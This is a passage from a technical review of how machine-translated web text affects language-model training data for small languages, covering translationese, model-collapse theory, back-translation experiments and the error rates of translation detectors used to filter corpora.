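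For someone building a model of a small language, though, the mixed comparison may be the realistic one. The MultiSynt researchers argue that the practical alternative to a large translated corpus is the small amount of native text left after strict filtering. But they tested only languages with a fair amount of native text, not those where translation increases the volume most, such as Maltese. For Maltese, the translated corpus supplies 178 billion tokens and HPLT 3.0 only about 1 billion, so less than 1% of the combined text would come from the Maltese web.

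Each model also had only one training run, so part of every difference between models is random. This matters little for a 15% gap averaged over five languages but could matter for the comparison of translation systems. In Swedish, the only language with models for all three systems, the benchmark scores were indistinguishable. But native speakers of seven languages had rated Tower+ well above OPUS-MT, and the language-model judge ranked the trained models' writing in the same order. So translation quality seems to have affected how the models wrote, with no detectable effect on their benchmark scores.

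### Tests that are themselves translations

Most of the benchmarks in the headline comparison are multiple-choice tests, on which a model can succeed without writing a sentence. Many are also translated from English. A model trained on pages translated from English has an advantage on these tests, because its training data covers similar topics in similar wording.

The MultiSynt researchers checked this by converting benchmark questions and training documents to lists of numbers and finding the 20 documents closest to each question. If the two corpora covered the benchmark's subjects equally, half of these documents would come from each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 82% came from the translated corpus. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, 53% did. This doesn't prove that the overlap caused the gains, but the Norwegian results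 also suggest it, because the same models ranked differently depending on whether the questions were originally written in English or Norwegian.

The training data might also have contained copies of the benchmark questions. To test for this, the team trained a smaller English model twice, once on all the source documents and once without the roughly 35,000 that overlapped with benchmarks. The two models scored about the same throughout training, so memorised questions are an unlikely explanation.

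Translated tests are common well beyond this experiment. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. They counted each dataset-language pair once, so a dataset in ten languages counts ten times. Of these pairs, 56% are translations from English, 36% are native and 8% are partly adapted. Europe and East Asia have the highest shares of translations, and Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest share of native tests.

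African languages remain hard to evaluate even with more native tests. Low-resource languages typically have tests for only one to three kinds of task, often translation or sentiment classification, while the best-resourced languages have a median of 14 kinds. About a third of the languages appear in only one dataset. If that dataset is a translation, researchers cannot independently tell whether a model has learned the language or only its translated form.

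### Translationese from the last stages of training

After pretraining, shorter stages teach a model to follow instructions or perform a particular task. Developers who lack native examples for these stages often translate English ones. These translated datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but they can change a model's style considerably.

In an earlier study, *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) tested Swedish models before and after instruction tuning on machine-translated conversations. She again used pairs of sentences, but some of them contrasted natural Swedish with a literal rendering of English. For example, "hidden costs" should be "dolda kostnader", while the literal "gömda kostnader" uses a verb for physically hiding an object. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model gave the lower perplexity to the better sentence.

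| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish against translationese | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Swedish idioms | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Word choice | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Other errors by learners of Swedish | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The model kept its grammar but lost much of its preference for natural phrasing. It got 80 of the 134 translationese pairs right after tuning, down from 110 before. Two smaller models ended at exactly 50%, which is chance level. Most of the loss came early in tuning, so using fewer translated examples might not prevent it.

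The experiment had no comparison group that received native Swedish instructions. Part of the loss may also reflect a change of register, as Kunz notes, because instruction data is formal and technical whatever its origin, while many of the natural alternatives in the test are conversational. *The Art of Asking* (2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who compared native and translated instruction data and found that native data can beat translated data, particularly when the test requires the model to write or when its questions originated in the target language. The standard multilingual suites mostly lack such tests.

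Many Swedish models also lean towards translationese even without translated instructions. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, found that smaller models often prefer the literal phrasing to the idiomatic one even when they see only the Swedish. Showing them the English original strengthened the preference.

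*Lost in Literalism* reports a related effect in models' translations. Li, Zhang and colleagues had expert translators mark unnatural passages in the output of several language models. In 43% of GPT-4's translations, the marked passages made up more than a fifth of the text. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to polish these translations, the figure fell to 25%, so the model could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

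Li and colleagues suspected that the human translations used to fine-tune models make their output unnatural. In a sample of 500 such translations, 40.4% of the English–Chinese and 34.2% of the German–English examples had more than a fifth of their text marked as unnatural. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 31,600 examples in three versions: the originals, new translations by GPT-4, and the originals polished by GPT-4. Only polishing consistently made the models' translations more natural. Expert translators ranked the three Llama models from best to worst, and for English–Chinese the one trained on polished examples had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the one trained on the originals.

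Removing the least natural fifth of the examples also improved naturalness and estimated quality, but removing too many made both worse. These experiments show that fine-tuning data is one source of translationese in model output. Machine-translated text in pretraining data could be another, particularly in languages with less native text than Chinese or German, but Li and colleagues leave the role of pretraining data for future work.

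Translated instructions can also be useful despite their effect on style. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that adding translated Hindi examples to English ones made a model clearly better at Hindi tasks. Quality filters discarded about half of the translated examples, but keeping the noisy ones did not necessarily lower scores. Three of the four test sets are Hindi versions of well-known English ones, so losses like those Kunz measured in Swedish might not have shown up.

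### What carries over to contamination

These experiments differ from the situation of a corpus builder with a contaminated crawl in ways that affect the benefits and the losses differently.

The benefits depend on which documents are translated, and nobody chooses the machine-translated pages that end up in a crawl. Many of them are probably low-effort articles like those Thompson and colleagues found, and a good translation wouldn't make them informative. The result that translated text beat native text by 15% is therefore no reason to leave unlabelled machine translation in a corpus. The translation system matters too. Even OPUS-MT, the weakest system in the MultiSynt experiments, is neural, while the web also holds output from rule-based and statistical systems. Kunz's correlation between translation quality and perplexity suggests that this older text would do more damage, although she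 tested only one translator.

The losses in idiom and local knowledge are more likely to carry over, because they come from translating English pages, whichever system is used, and English is probably the most common source of translated web text. The loss in grammatical accuracy probably carries over too. English is structurally distant from most low-resource languages, and Kunz's results suggest, with the reservations above, that structural distance makes this loss larger.

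Most of these experiments also compare a fully translated corpus with a supposedly native one, whereas a real crawl contains an unknown mixture. Doshi and colleagues come closest to a mixture with their extra 10% of web text, and its large benefit suggests that a small amount of native text may help a lot. But they added it after the translated text, when it may have a larger effect than it would if it were scattered through a crawl.

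The supposedly native corpora are a mixture too. HPLT 2.0 and the web text of Doshi and colleagues come from the same kind of crawl that this contamination affects, and nobody verified that people wrote them. This would make the measured losses too small. If a model would score 80 when trained on pure native text and 70 on pure machine translation, and the score falls in proportion, a "native" corpus that is really 30% machine translation would give 77. The experiment would then find a loss of 7 points instead of the true 10. The error should be largest in low-resource languages, where the contamination is probably heaviest.

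### Removing the text and training again

A direct test would compare three models trained on a real crawl: one on the full corpus, one on the corpus without the text a detector flags as machine translation, and one on the corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. The third model is needed because a smaller corpus usually makes a worse model, whatever text is removed.

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* comes close to this design. It filtered every non-English Wikipedia by deleting text in the wrong script and exact and near-duplicate articles. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, since most duplicates were short. The Cebuano edition, written largely by programs, lost about 80% of its articles. Models trained on the filtered editions mostly matched or outperformed models trained on the originals, with the largest gains in the lowest-quality editions.

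The filters caught some failed machine translations, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one. But they did not test for machine translation itself, so any fluent translation in the right script would have passed. The results therefore support removing obviously bad text from small corpora, even if that means losing many documents. They don't show whether removing readable machine translation would also help.

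Filters based on perplexity, like those of Doshi and Li, would catch somewhat more, but they also miss fluent translationese. Kunz's Swedish model gave the incorrect phrase "gömda kostnader" a lower perplexity than the correct one, so a filter using this model would have favoured the translationese.

A filter that targeted machine translation directly would introduce its own errors. In the earlier example of 4,000 native and 6,000 machine-translated documents, the strict threshold left a corpus that was still 48% machine-translated. If a model trained on that corpus were no better, researchers couldn't tell whether machine translation was harmless or whether too much of it had remained.

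## Theory and simulation of the feedback loop

The training experiments described so far cover a single generation of models. In a feedback loop, each generation is trained on text generated by the previous one, so small losses may add up. Most research on such loops concerns models trained on their own output, and only a few experiments involve translation.

### Refitting a curve to its own samples

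A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a mean, which is its centre, and a variance, which measures its spread. Take *n* random numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1 and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own average. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the expected fitted variance is not 1 but (*n* − 1)/*n*. If each new curve is fitted to *n* numbers drawn from the previous one, the expected variance after *k* generations is

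(1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

With 100 numbers per generation, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With 1,000 numbers, about 90% is left.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias but doesn't prevent the loss. Random errors now raise and lower the variance equally on average, but they multiply across generations, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the variance 1% lower. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero, over a number of generations roughly proportional to *n*. They conclude that the process could be very slow for real models, which train on enormous samples.

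Their result for words is more relevant to language. They consider a model that only records how often each word occurs. It writes a new corpus by drawing words at those rates, the next model counts the words in that corpus, and so on. A word that fails to appear once can never return. If it occurred λ times in the original corpus, its probability of surviving *k* generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ/*k*)

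A word with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive 100 generations, while a word with 10 occurrences has a guaranteed probability of only about 10%. Smaller languages have smaller corpora, so more of their vocabulary is that rare.

### Model collapse and the reply to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the next model's training set, so that each generation represents reality less accurately. Rare events disappear first, and later models produce a narrow range of output with little resemblance to the original data. They identify three causes: random error from finite samples, models that may be too simple to represent the data, and training that may not find the best fit.

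They tested this on OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue every 64-token passage of the training set with another 64 tokens. These continuations became the next generation's training set. After fine-tuning on real text, the model had an average perplexity of 34 on real test articles. Training on generated text alone raised this by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, the researchers added a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and perplexity rose only slightly. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

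Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this design discards the original data, while the web mostly keeps old text and adds new text to it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used each generation to produce a collection of the same size. Error on real test stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier stories.

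The accumulated training sets were also larger, which could explain the difference, so the researchers reran the replacement series with synthetic training sets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly, so both keeping the original data and having more data mattered.

For a simple linear model, they could calculate the error exactly. If *E* is the error of the model trained on real data, the error in generation *n* is

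- *E* × *n* when new data replaces old data
- *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) when data accumulates

By the tenth generation, the error is 10 times the original if each new batch replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing pool.

This answers the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a bounded error can still be harmful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data performs worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text in the language experiments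 was already synthetic. The models also picked their words partly at random. The researchers left deterministic output for later work, which matters for translation because translation systems usually aim for the most probable wording.

The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error grows without limit, while Shumailov and colleagues also count the early loss of rare events. A position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), addresses this confusion. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), it argues that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. The early loss is the relevant one for a corpus builder in a small language, because a Swahili model, for example, can lose rare words and idioms long before its average error looks alarming.

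### When some new text is real

Neither series included any new human writing after the first generation, but people keep publishing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, added new real data to the Gaussian example. Each new batch mixes real data with samples from the latest model, all data accumulates, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. They proved that the fitted curve approaches the true one as long as real data makes up a fixed share of each batch, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough.

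The share strongly affects the speed. This table shows how much more data the model needs to halve its squared error in estimating the mean. The row for 75% applies their formula to a case they don't give.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | The error never halves |

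When only synthetic data is added, the error also stays bounded, at between one and two times its value after the first real batch. The results agree with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues and also show that, in this case, the original sample permanently limits the model's accuracy.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small photographs in the same way. The models with more real data did better throughout, as the theory predicts. But with a high synthetic share, improvement eventually stopped, although the theory predicts that it should have continued. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be the cause. Real systems may therefore do worse than the Gaussian model.

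### What changes when the model translates

People keep writing new English pages, and translating them keeps bringing new names and subjects into Swahili even if nobody writes in Swahili. A model trained on its own output has no such supply of new material. But the translation system determines the Swahili words and sentence patterns, and only native writing can correct them.

The amount of native text in a small language may hardly grow. The table projects the machine-translated share of a corpus that starts with 4,000 native documents and gains 1,000 machine translations a year. In one column nobody adds native text, and in the other people add 100 native documents a year.

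| Year | No new native text | 100 native documents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 48% |
| 6 | 60% | 57% |
| 16 | 80% | 74% |
| 36 | 90% | 83% |

The translated share approaches 100% without new native text and 1,000/1,100, or 91%, with it. The two columns differ little for years, but in Turgeman and Tirer's model, the long-term error falls below its starting level only with new native text. Even then, halving the error takes about 45 times as much data.

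The projection assumes that native documents stay in the corpus. But websites close, and a builder who uses only recent crawls loses the older native pages, which brings the design closer to replacing old data with new. A perplexity filter could have the same effect because it also discards unusual native writing.

The theory also assumes that synthetic data improves along with the model, but old translations on the web don't improve. If 20% of a corpus comes from a system that used some word twice as often as native writers do, the word is 20% too frequent in the whole corpus. Collecting ten times as much text in the same proportions would not reduce this excess.

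### Bias works faster than chance

In the Gaussian and word-count examples, the generated samples follow the model's own probabilities, but translation systems add a systematic bias because they favour common forms. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, gives an example from French, where "president" can be "président" (masculine) or "présidente" (feminine). In an earlier study she cites, translation systems produced too many masculine forms, and the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. She expects repeated training to remove more such forms.

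Suppose feminine forms make up 20% of a corpus, and each system halves the odds of choosing the rarer form. If each system trains only on the output of the one before, the share of feminine forms falls to 11% in the first generation, then to 6%, 3% and 1.5%. By contrast, chance alone would hardly change the share of a word that occurs thousands of times.

Including native text in every training corpus limits the decline in feminine forms, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues would predict. If 40% of each corpus is native and the rest is the latest system's output, the share of feminine forms settles at about 12%, still much lower than in native writing.

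The size of the bias in real systems is uncertain, and not every study has found a poorer vocabulary in machine translations. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024) cites one in which the neural systems in the 2019 WMT news task matched human translators in vocabulary richness. Another study found a richer vocabulary in machine translations from English into Slovenian, but traced much of that richness to errors and inconsistencies. A higher type-token ratio could therefore indicate a worse translation.

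Repeated training can also change text without making it uniformly simpler. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) used five openly available models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reports that surface markers become more frequent while deep syntax is lost. A corpus builder who tracked only vocabulary could miss the loss of syntax.

### Experiments with translation systems

Developers have deliberately trained translation systems on machine output for years, using back-translation. To build an English-to-German system, they take native German sentences, translate them into English with a German-to-English system, and train on the resulting pairs. The English side is machine-made, but the German side, which the system learns to write, is native. In iterative back-translation, the improved system then produces training data for the German-to-English system, and the process repeats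 in alternating directions.

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020), in *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?*, ran 60 rounds of this feedback loop with English and German news text. They started from six different systems and trained the new ones only on synthetic sentence pairs, a million per round. The table gives BLEU scores for four of the six.

| Starting system | German to English, before → after | English to German, before → after |
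|---|---|---|
| Neural, all available human translations | 32.5 → 29.6 | 27.6 → 24.9 |
| Neural, 100,000 human translations | 15.2 → 25.0 | 12.5 → 20.8 |
| Statistical, all available human translations | 25.5 → 28.3 | 20.5 → 23.3 |
| Commercial rule-based system | 19.1 → 27.3 | 15.6 → 22.8 |

Weak systems improved greatly in BLEU and the strongest got worse. The systems also became more alike, with the average BLEU overlap between their German-to-English translations rising from 28.2 to 49.3.

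The decline of the strongest system fits the replacement experiments, because the later rounds left out its human-translated training data. Artetxe and colleagues note that mixing real and synthetic pairs would probably work better in practice. But 60 rounds did not cause a collapse, probably because native text was on the output side in every round. Web contamination puts machine translations on the output side, which this experiment does not test.

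Results in other languages are less encouraging. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the NLLB-200 paper, describes back-translations for low-resource languages as often noisy and degenerate. The project ran only one round of back-translation to save computing time. *Iterative Batch Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that repeated rounds help only in some language pairs, and that errors from one round can outweigh what is useful in the next. Labelling the synthetic sentences made further rounds useful in languages where they had not been. In *The Saturation Point of Backtranslation* (2025), back-translation no longer improved an English–Gujarati system that already scored 43.8 BLEU.

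Machine output seems more harmful when it is the text a model learns to write. *Regurgitative Training* (2024) found that training on a language model's translations gave worse results than training on real ones, and attributed this to translation errors and a less varied vocabulary. This is one step of the loop. In the next, the weaker model would translate new text to train another model. None of these studies repeats that step over many generations in a low-resource language.

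The web also differs from most simulations in that a new model learns from many other companies' systems, not just from its own predecessor. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models deliberately training on each other's data. Different systems could cancel out each other's errors, or they could reinforce a shared preference for common forms. Artetxe and colleagues' systems grew more similar, which suggests that differences between starting points can disappear, but all their final systems used the same design and news text.

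### Evidence for each link

The loop has four steps, and researchers have observed parts of each. The table separates these observations from what they infer or have not tested.

| Step | Observed | Inferred or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes MT output | Plug-in code on web pages, and uncorrected machine translations in small Wikipedias | How much of each language's web is machine-translated |
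| The output enters a training corpus | Pages from translation plug-ins among the sentence pairs Google collected for training in 2011 | The machine-translated share of today's pretraining corpora |
| It changes the model | Weaker grammar and higher perplexity in small models trained on translated text | The effect of unlabelled translations mixed into a real crawl |
| That model's output returns to the web | Text by language models in recent crawls | Whether this text has traits that the models learned from earlier machine translations |

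The evidence that machine translations are published is the strongest, and only the quantity is in doubt, since Thompson and colleagues had to infer it. The 2011 case is direct evidence that they enter corpora, though that corpus was training data for a translation system, not a general language model. Machine translations almost certainly enter today's corpora too, since fluent ones pass the filters. The evidence on how they affect models is the best controlled, but the results are mixed. The experiments, including those by Kunz, cover one generation and mostly use fully translated corpora.

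The evidence for the feedback loop is weakest at the step where model output returns to the web. Establishing this step requires showing both that model output is published and that it carries features the models learned from older translations. NLLB-200 comes close to a complete example. Its developers trained it partly on back-translations, Wikipedia's MinT service offers its output to editors, and pretraining corpora include Wikipedia. However, back-translation uses the machine-made text as input, not as the output the model learns to produce, and nobody has traced a sentence from NLLB-200 through an article into a later model's output.

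A full turn of the loop is therefore inferred from parts observed separately, and how its effects accumulate over several turns is known only from theory and simulation. Machine translation has also improved greatly in the almost thirty years that the loop could have operated, so any damage must have been smaller than the gains from better methods and more data, at least in languages with plenty of both. This is weaker evidence about languages with little native text, where the gains are smaller and the translated share is larger.

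The feedback loop has probably run for only a few generations so far. The web's translations come from a few major types of system, each with several versions, whereas most theorems describe what happens after very many generations. With 100 samples per generation, a Gaussian repeatedly refitted to its own samples loses only about 10% of its variance in ten generations, and real corpora are far larger. If the loop is already doing harm, systematic bias is a more likely cause than random loss.

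Researchers could look for one full cycle of the feedback loop by tracing a distinctive mistake, such as a wrong phrase that one old translation system produced regularly and native speakers never use. They could train one model on a crawl that contains that system's pages and another on the same crawl without them, then check whether only the first model uses the phrase. To show that the mistake returned to the web, they would also have to find it in new pages that the first model wrote or translated.

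## What a detector can do where translated text dominates

Researchers measure a detector's error rates on test sets where they choose the share of machine-translated texts. In a crawl they don't control this share, called the contamination rate, and it varies by language. The same detector can therefore be useful in one language and nearly useless in another.

### From error rates to a filtered corpus

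Call the contamination rate *π*, the detector's MT recall *r* and its false-positive rate *f*. The detector rightly flags a share *πr* of the corpus and wrongly flags a share (1 − *π*)*f*. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If the corpus builder deletes every flagged document, the machine-translated share of what remains is

MT share left = *π*(1 − *r*) / (*π*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*))

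A detector with a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, about what the better encoders of Yemanberhan and colleagues reached on Swahili. The table shows how this detector would classify 10,000 documents, with everything that is not machine-translated counted as native text for simplicity.

| Contamination rate | Documents flagged | Flags that are right | MT share after filtering | Native documents lost |
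|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,250 | 16% | 1.9% | 1,900 of 9,500 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 78% | 27% | 1,000 of 5,000 |
| 80% | 6,000 | 93% | 60% | 400 of 2,000 |

At 5% contamination, the builder deletes 1,900 native documents to remove 350 machine translations, which is hardly worth doing. At 80%, nearly every flagged document is machine-translated, but the filtered corpus still contains 2,400 machine translations and 1,600 native documents. The high precision mostly reflects the makeup of the corpus, since flagging documents at random would be right 80% of the time.

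Filtering multiplies the ratio of machine-translated to native documents by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), where *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate. This factor is 0.375 here, so at 80% contamination the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. Reducing the machine-translated share to 5% would require a ratio of 1/19, and therefore a recall of about 99% at a false-positive rate of 0.2.

On the Swahili FLORES+ test, the best encoder detected 76.8% of the machine translations and recognised 73.2% of the human translations. If it recognises native text equally well, filtering a corpus that is 80% machine-translated would leave one that is 56% machine-translated and delete 27% of the native text. The best Afrikaans encoder detected 97.8% of the machine translations and recognised 96.2% of the human ones, which would leave a corpus with the same initial share only 8% machine-translated. But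 it was tested on four translation systems that it had seen in training. In English and Spanish, the detection rate fell by 6 to 12 points on unseen systems. A ten-point drop in Afrikaans would leave the corpus 34% machine-translated.

Haddow and colleagues describe a similar problem in crawling for translated sentence pairs. In low-resource languages, these pairs are so rare that even a small false-positive rate fills the collection with noise. In a heavily contaminated language, native text is rare, and the noise is the machine translations that a detector misses.

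### Estimating the contamination rate

A builder who doesn't know *π* can still observe *q*, the share of the corpus that the detector flags. Since *q* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*,

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the correction used earlier for register labels. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the 1978 paper that used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the detector above flags 60% of a corpus, the estimated translated share is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 80%. So a detector that is far too weak to clean this corpus can still estimate how much of it is translated, as long as its error rates are the same there.

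A detector's measured error rates may not hold on the web's older translations. If 80% of a corpus is machine-translated, and the detector has a false positive rate of 0.2 but a recall of only 0.5 on translation systems it wasn't trained on, it flags 44% of the corpus. A builder who still assumes a recall of 0.7 would then estimate that 48% of the corpus is machine-translated.

Underestimating the false-positive rate makes a corpus look more contaminated than it is, and the effect is largest in clean corpora. Suppose a builder assumes a rate of 0.2, but the rate on real web pages is 0.3. A corpus with 5% contamination then appears to have 24%, while one with 80% appears to have 84%. So a builder working on a heavily contaminated language most needs to know the recall, while a builder working on English most needs to know the false-positive rate.

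A detector's false-positive rate and recall can both be badly off when researchers estimate them from benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues, who studied AI-generated text, set their main detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on human-written benchmark text. On crawled pages from before 2022, the same detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. The benchmarks could also have inflated recall, because the detector had been trained on part of one of them. Leaving that benchmark out lowered measured recall on English from 0.899 to 0.725, and keeping it would have made the estimate of AI-generated text about a fifth too low. Testing a translation detector only on output from translation systems it saw in training carries the same risk.

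The recall and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit of text, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out in a study of AI models that check the work of other AI systems. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of native sentences and a builder counts a page as machine-translated if any of its sentences is flagged. If the errors are independent, 89% of native ten-sentence pages will be counted as machine-translated. Putting the sentence-level rate of 0.2 into the formula would then give a meaningless result.

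Some wrong inputs can be detected because they produce impossible estimates. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative when the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. If the detector above flagged only 15% of a corpus, the formula would give −10%, so the assumed false-positive rate of 0.2 must be too high for that corpus. Freitag and colleagues' estimate of 102.5% for their news corpus likewise signals a wrong input.

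Even when the rates are right on average, builders estimate them from a limited number of test texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the result. The study used a language model to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. In tests, the model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study redrew these test results and its sample of papers at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the range containing 95% of the answers.

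If a detector has a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, both measured on 250 texts of each kind, an estimate of 80% has an approximate interval of 71% to 89%. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which applies the correction to drug discovery, warns that the interval can be too wide to be useful when the classifier is weak. Sentence-level mDeBERTa had a recall of 0.616 and a false-positive rate of 0.436 on conversational Swahili. With the same number of test texts, the interval for an estimate of 80% would run from about 52% to beyond 100%.

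Comparing contamination between two corpora is easier than measuring it in one. If the detector has the same error rates on both, the false positives cancel out, and the difference between the flagged shares is the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*. With the detector above, a 10-point rise in the flagged share between two crawls means a 20-point rise in contamination. The builder can tell the direction of the change without knowing the exact rates. But sites keep adopting new translation systems, so recall may differ between crawls from different years.

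### The missing native sample

Measuring a false-positive rate requires text that is certainly not machine-translated. In a small language, the available "native" sample may itself contain translations, as Valentini and colleagues concede about their Pashto Wikipedia articles. Suppose that a share *c* of the sample is really machine-translated. The measured false-positive rate is then (1 − *c*)*f* + *cr*. Putting this into the formula makes the detector's own rates cancel, leaving

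estimated contamination = (*π* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If the corpus is 80% machine-translated, the estimate is 71% when the reference sample is 30% machine-translated and 50% when the sample is 60% machine-translated. If the sample is as contaminated as the corpus, the estimate is zero, however good the detector is. A builder who takes "native" examples from the same crawl will therefore find little or no contamination in the corpus.

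A detector trained on contaminated examples also learns to accept machine translation as native. The perplexity filter that Doshi and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it relies on a small model trained on ordinary web text. If that text contains much machine translation, the filter will favor documents that resemble it.

### Where reliable native text can come from

A fairly small reference sample, around 700 documents, is enough to measure a false-positive rate of about 0.2 to within 3 percentage points, but training a detector takes more.

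One source of text without machine translation is text older than the language's first translation system, taken from dated crawls and Wikipedia's version histories. Visokay and colleagues treated 30 crawls from before 2022 as free of AI-generated text. As a check, they ran a second, commercial detector on 20,100 pages from those crawls, and it flagged only two. For machine translation, the clean period differs by language, because services added languages at different times. If a language first got a public translation system in 2022, no page captured in 2021 can contain that system's output.

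This method has some limitations. Early text still includes human translations, such as scripture, and may include output from experimental translators used before the official ones, as happened in the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Old pages also cover old subjects, which a classifier could learn to recognise instead of native style. For languages that translation services have supported since the 2000s, hardly any crawled text is early enough, so anyone building a detector would need older sources, such as digitised books and newspapers.

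Newspapers and broadcasters that employ people to write in the language are another source, but their recent work may include machine-written or machine-translated text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles and found signs of AI use in about 9%, more often in languages other than English. To test whether machine translation might explain the difference, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles. Translation mostly made AI use harder to detect, so it probably doesn't explain the higher rate. This also means that a detector of AI writing can't show that a publisher's articles are free of machine translation. A publisher's archive from before translation systems arrived would be safer, but it would consist mainly of news, and a false-positive rate measured on news may not apply to forums or blogs.

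Native speakers can also help, more reliably by establishing where a text came from than by judging whether it sounds natural. The two Czech readers who made that judgment marked 34% and 1% of texts as unnatural. Local editors and writers may know who wrote a page and whether that person translated it, and 700 documents is a manageable number to ask about. According to MIT Technology Review, Wikipedia is the only easily accessible online text in 27 languages. For these, a builder has to rely on the Wikipedia edition's version history and its editors.

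### Combining evidence about a page

Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering with machine translation detectors as well as multi-way parallelism, and a corpus builder can apply both to whole pages. Suppose a parallelism filter finds 60% of machine-translated pages and wrongly flags 5% of native ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows the results of combining this filter with the earlier text detector on a corpus of 8,000 machine-translated and 2,000 native pages, assuming their errors are independent.

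| Rule | Machine-translated pages left | Native pages left | MT share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Delete what the text detector flags | 2,400 | 1,600 | 60% |
| Delete what either method flags | 960 | 1,520 | 39% |
| Delete only what both methods flag | 4,640 | 1,980 | 70% |

Deleting every page that either method flags gives the cleanest corpus but loses almost a quarter of the native pages, whereas deleting only the pages that both flag loses 20 native pages. The pages that both flag would also make good training examples for a better detector, since more than 99% of them are machine-translated, by whatever systems web publishers have used.

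The assumption of independent errors is reasonable for some pairs of methods and wrong for others. Visokay and colleagues tested it on a trained classifier and a perplexity-based score. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the two detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI-generated text, their misses were moderately correlated (0.27). The classifier's misses were more strongly correlated with those of another detector from the same company (0.43). Parallelism and a text classifier use very different evidence, so their errors should overlap less than those of two classifiers. They would still share some errors, for example on human-translated scripture.

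### Tagging and weighting instead of deleting

A builder can also keep the flagged documents and tag them, as Riley, Freitag and their colleagues did. Other experiments have tested how much the tags help, mostly in translation systems, which learn from sentence pairs.

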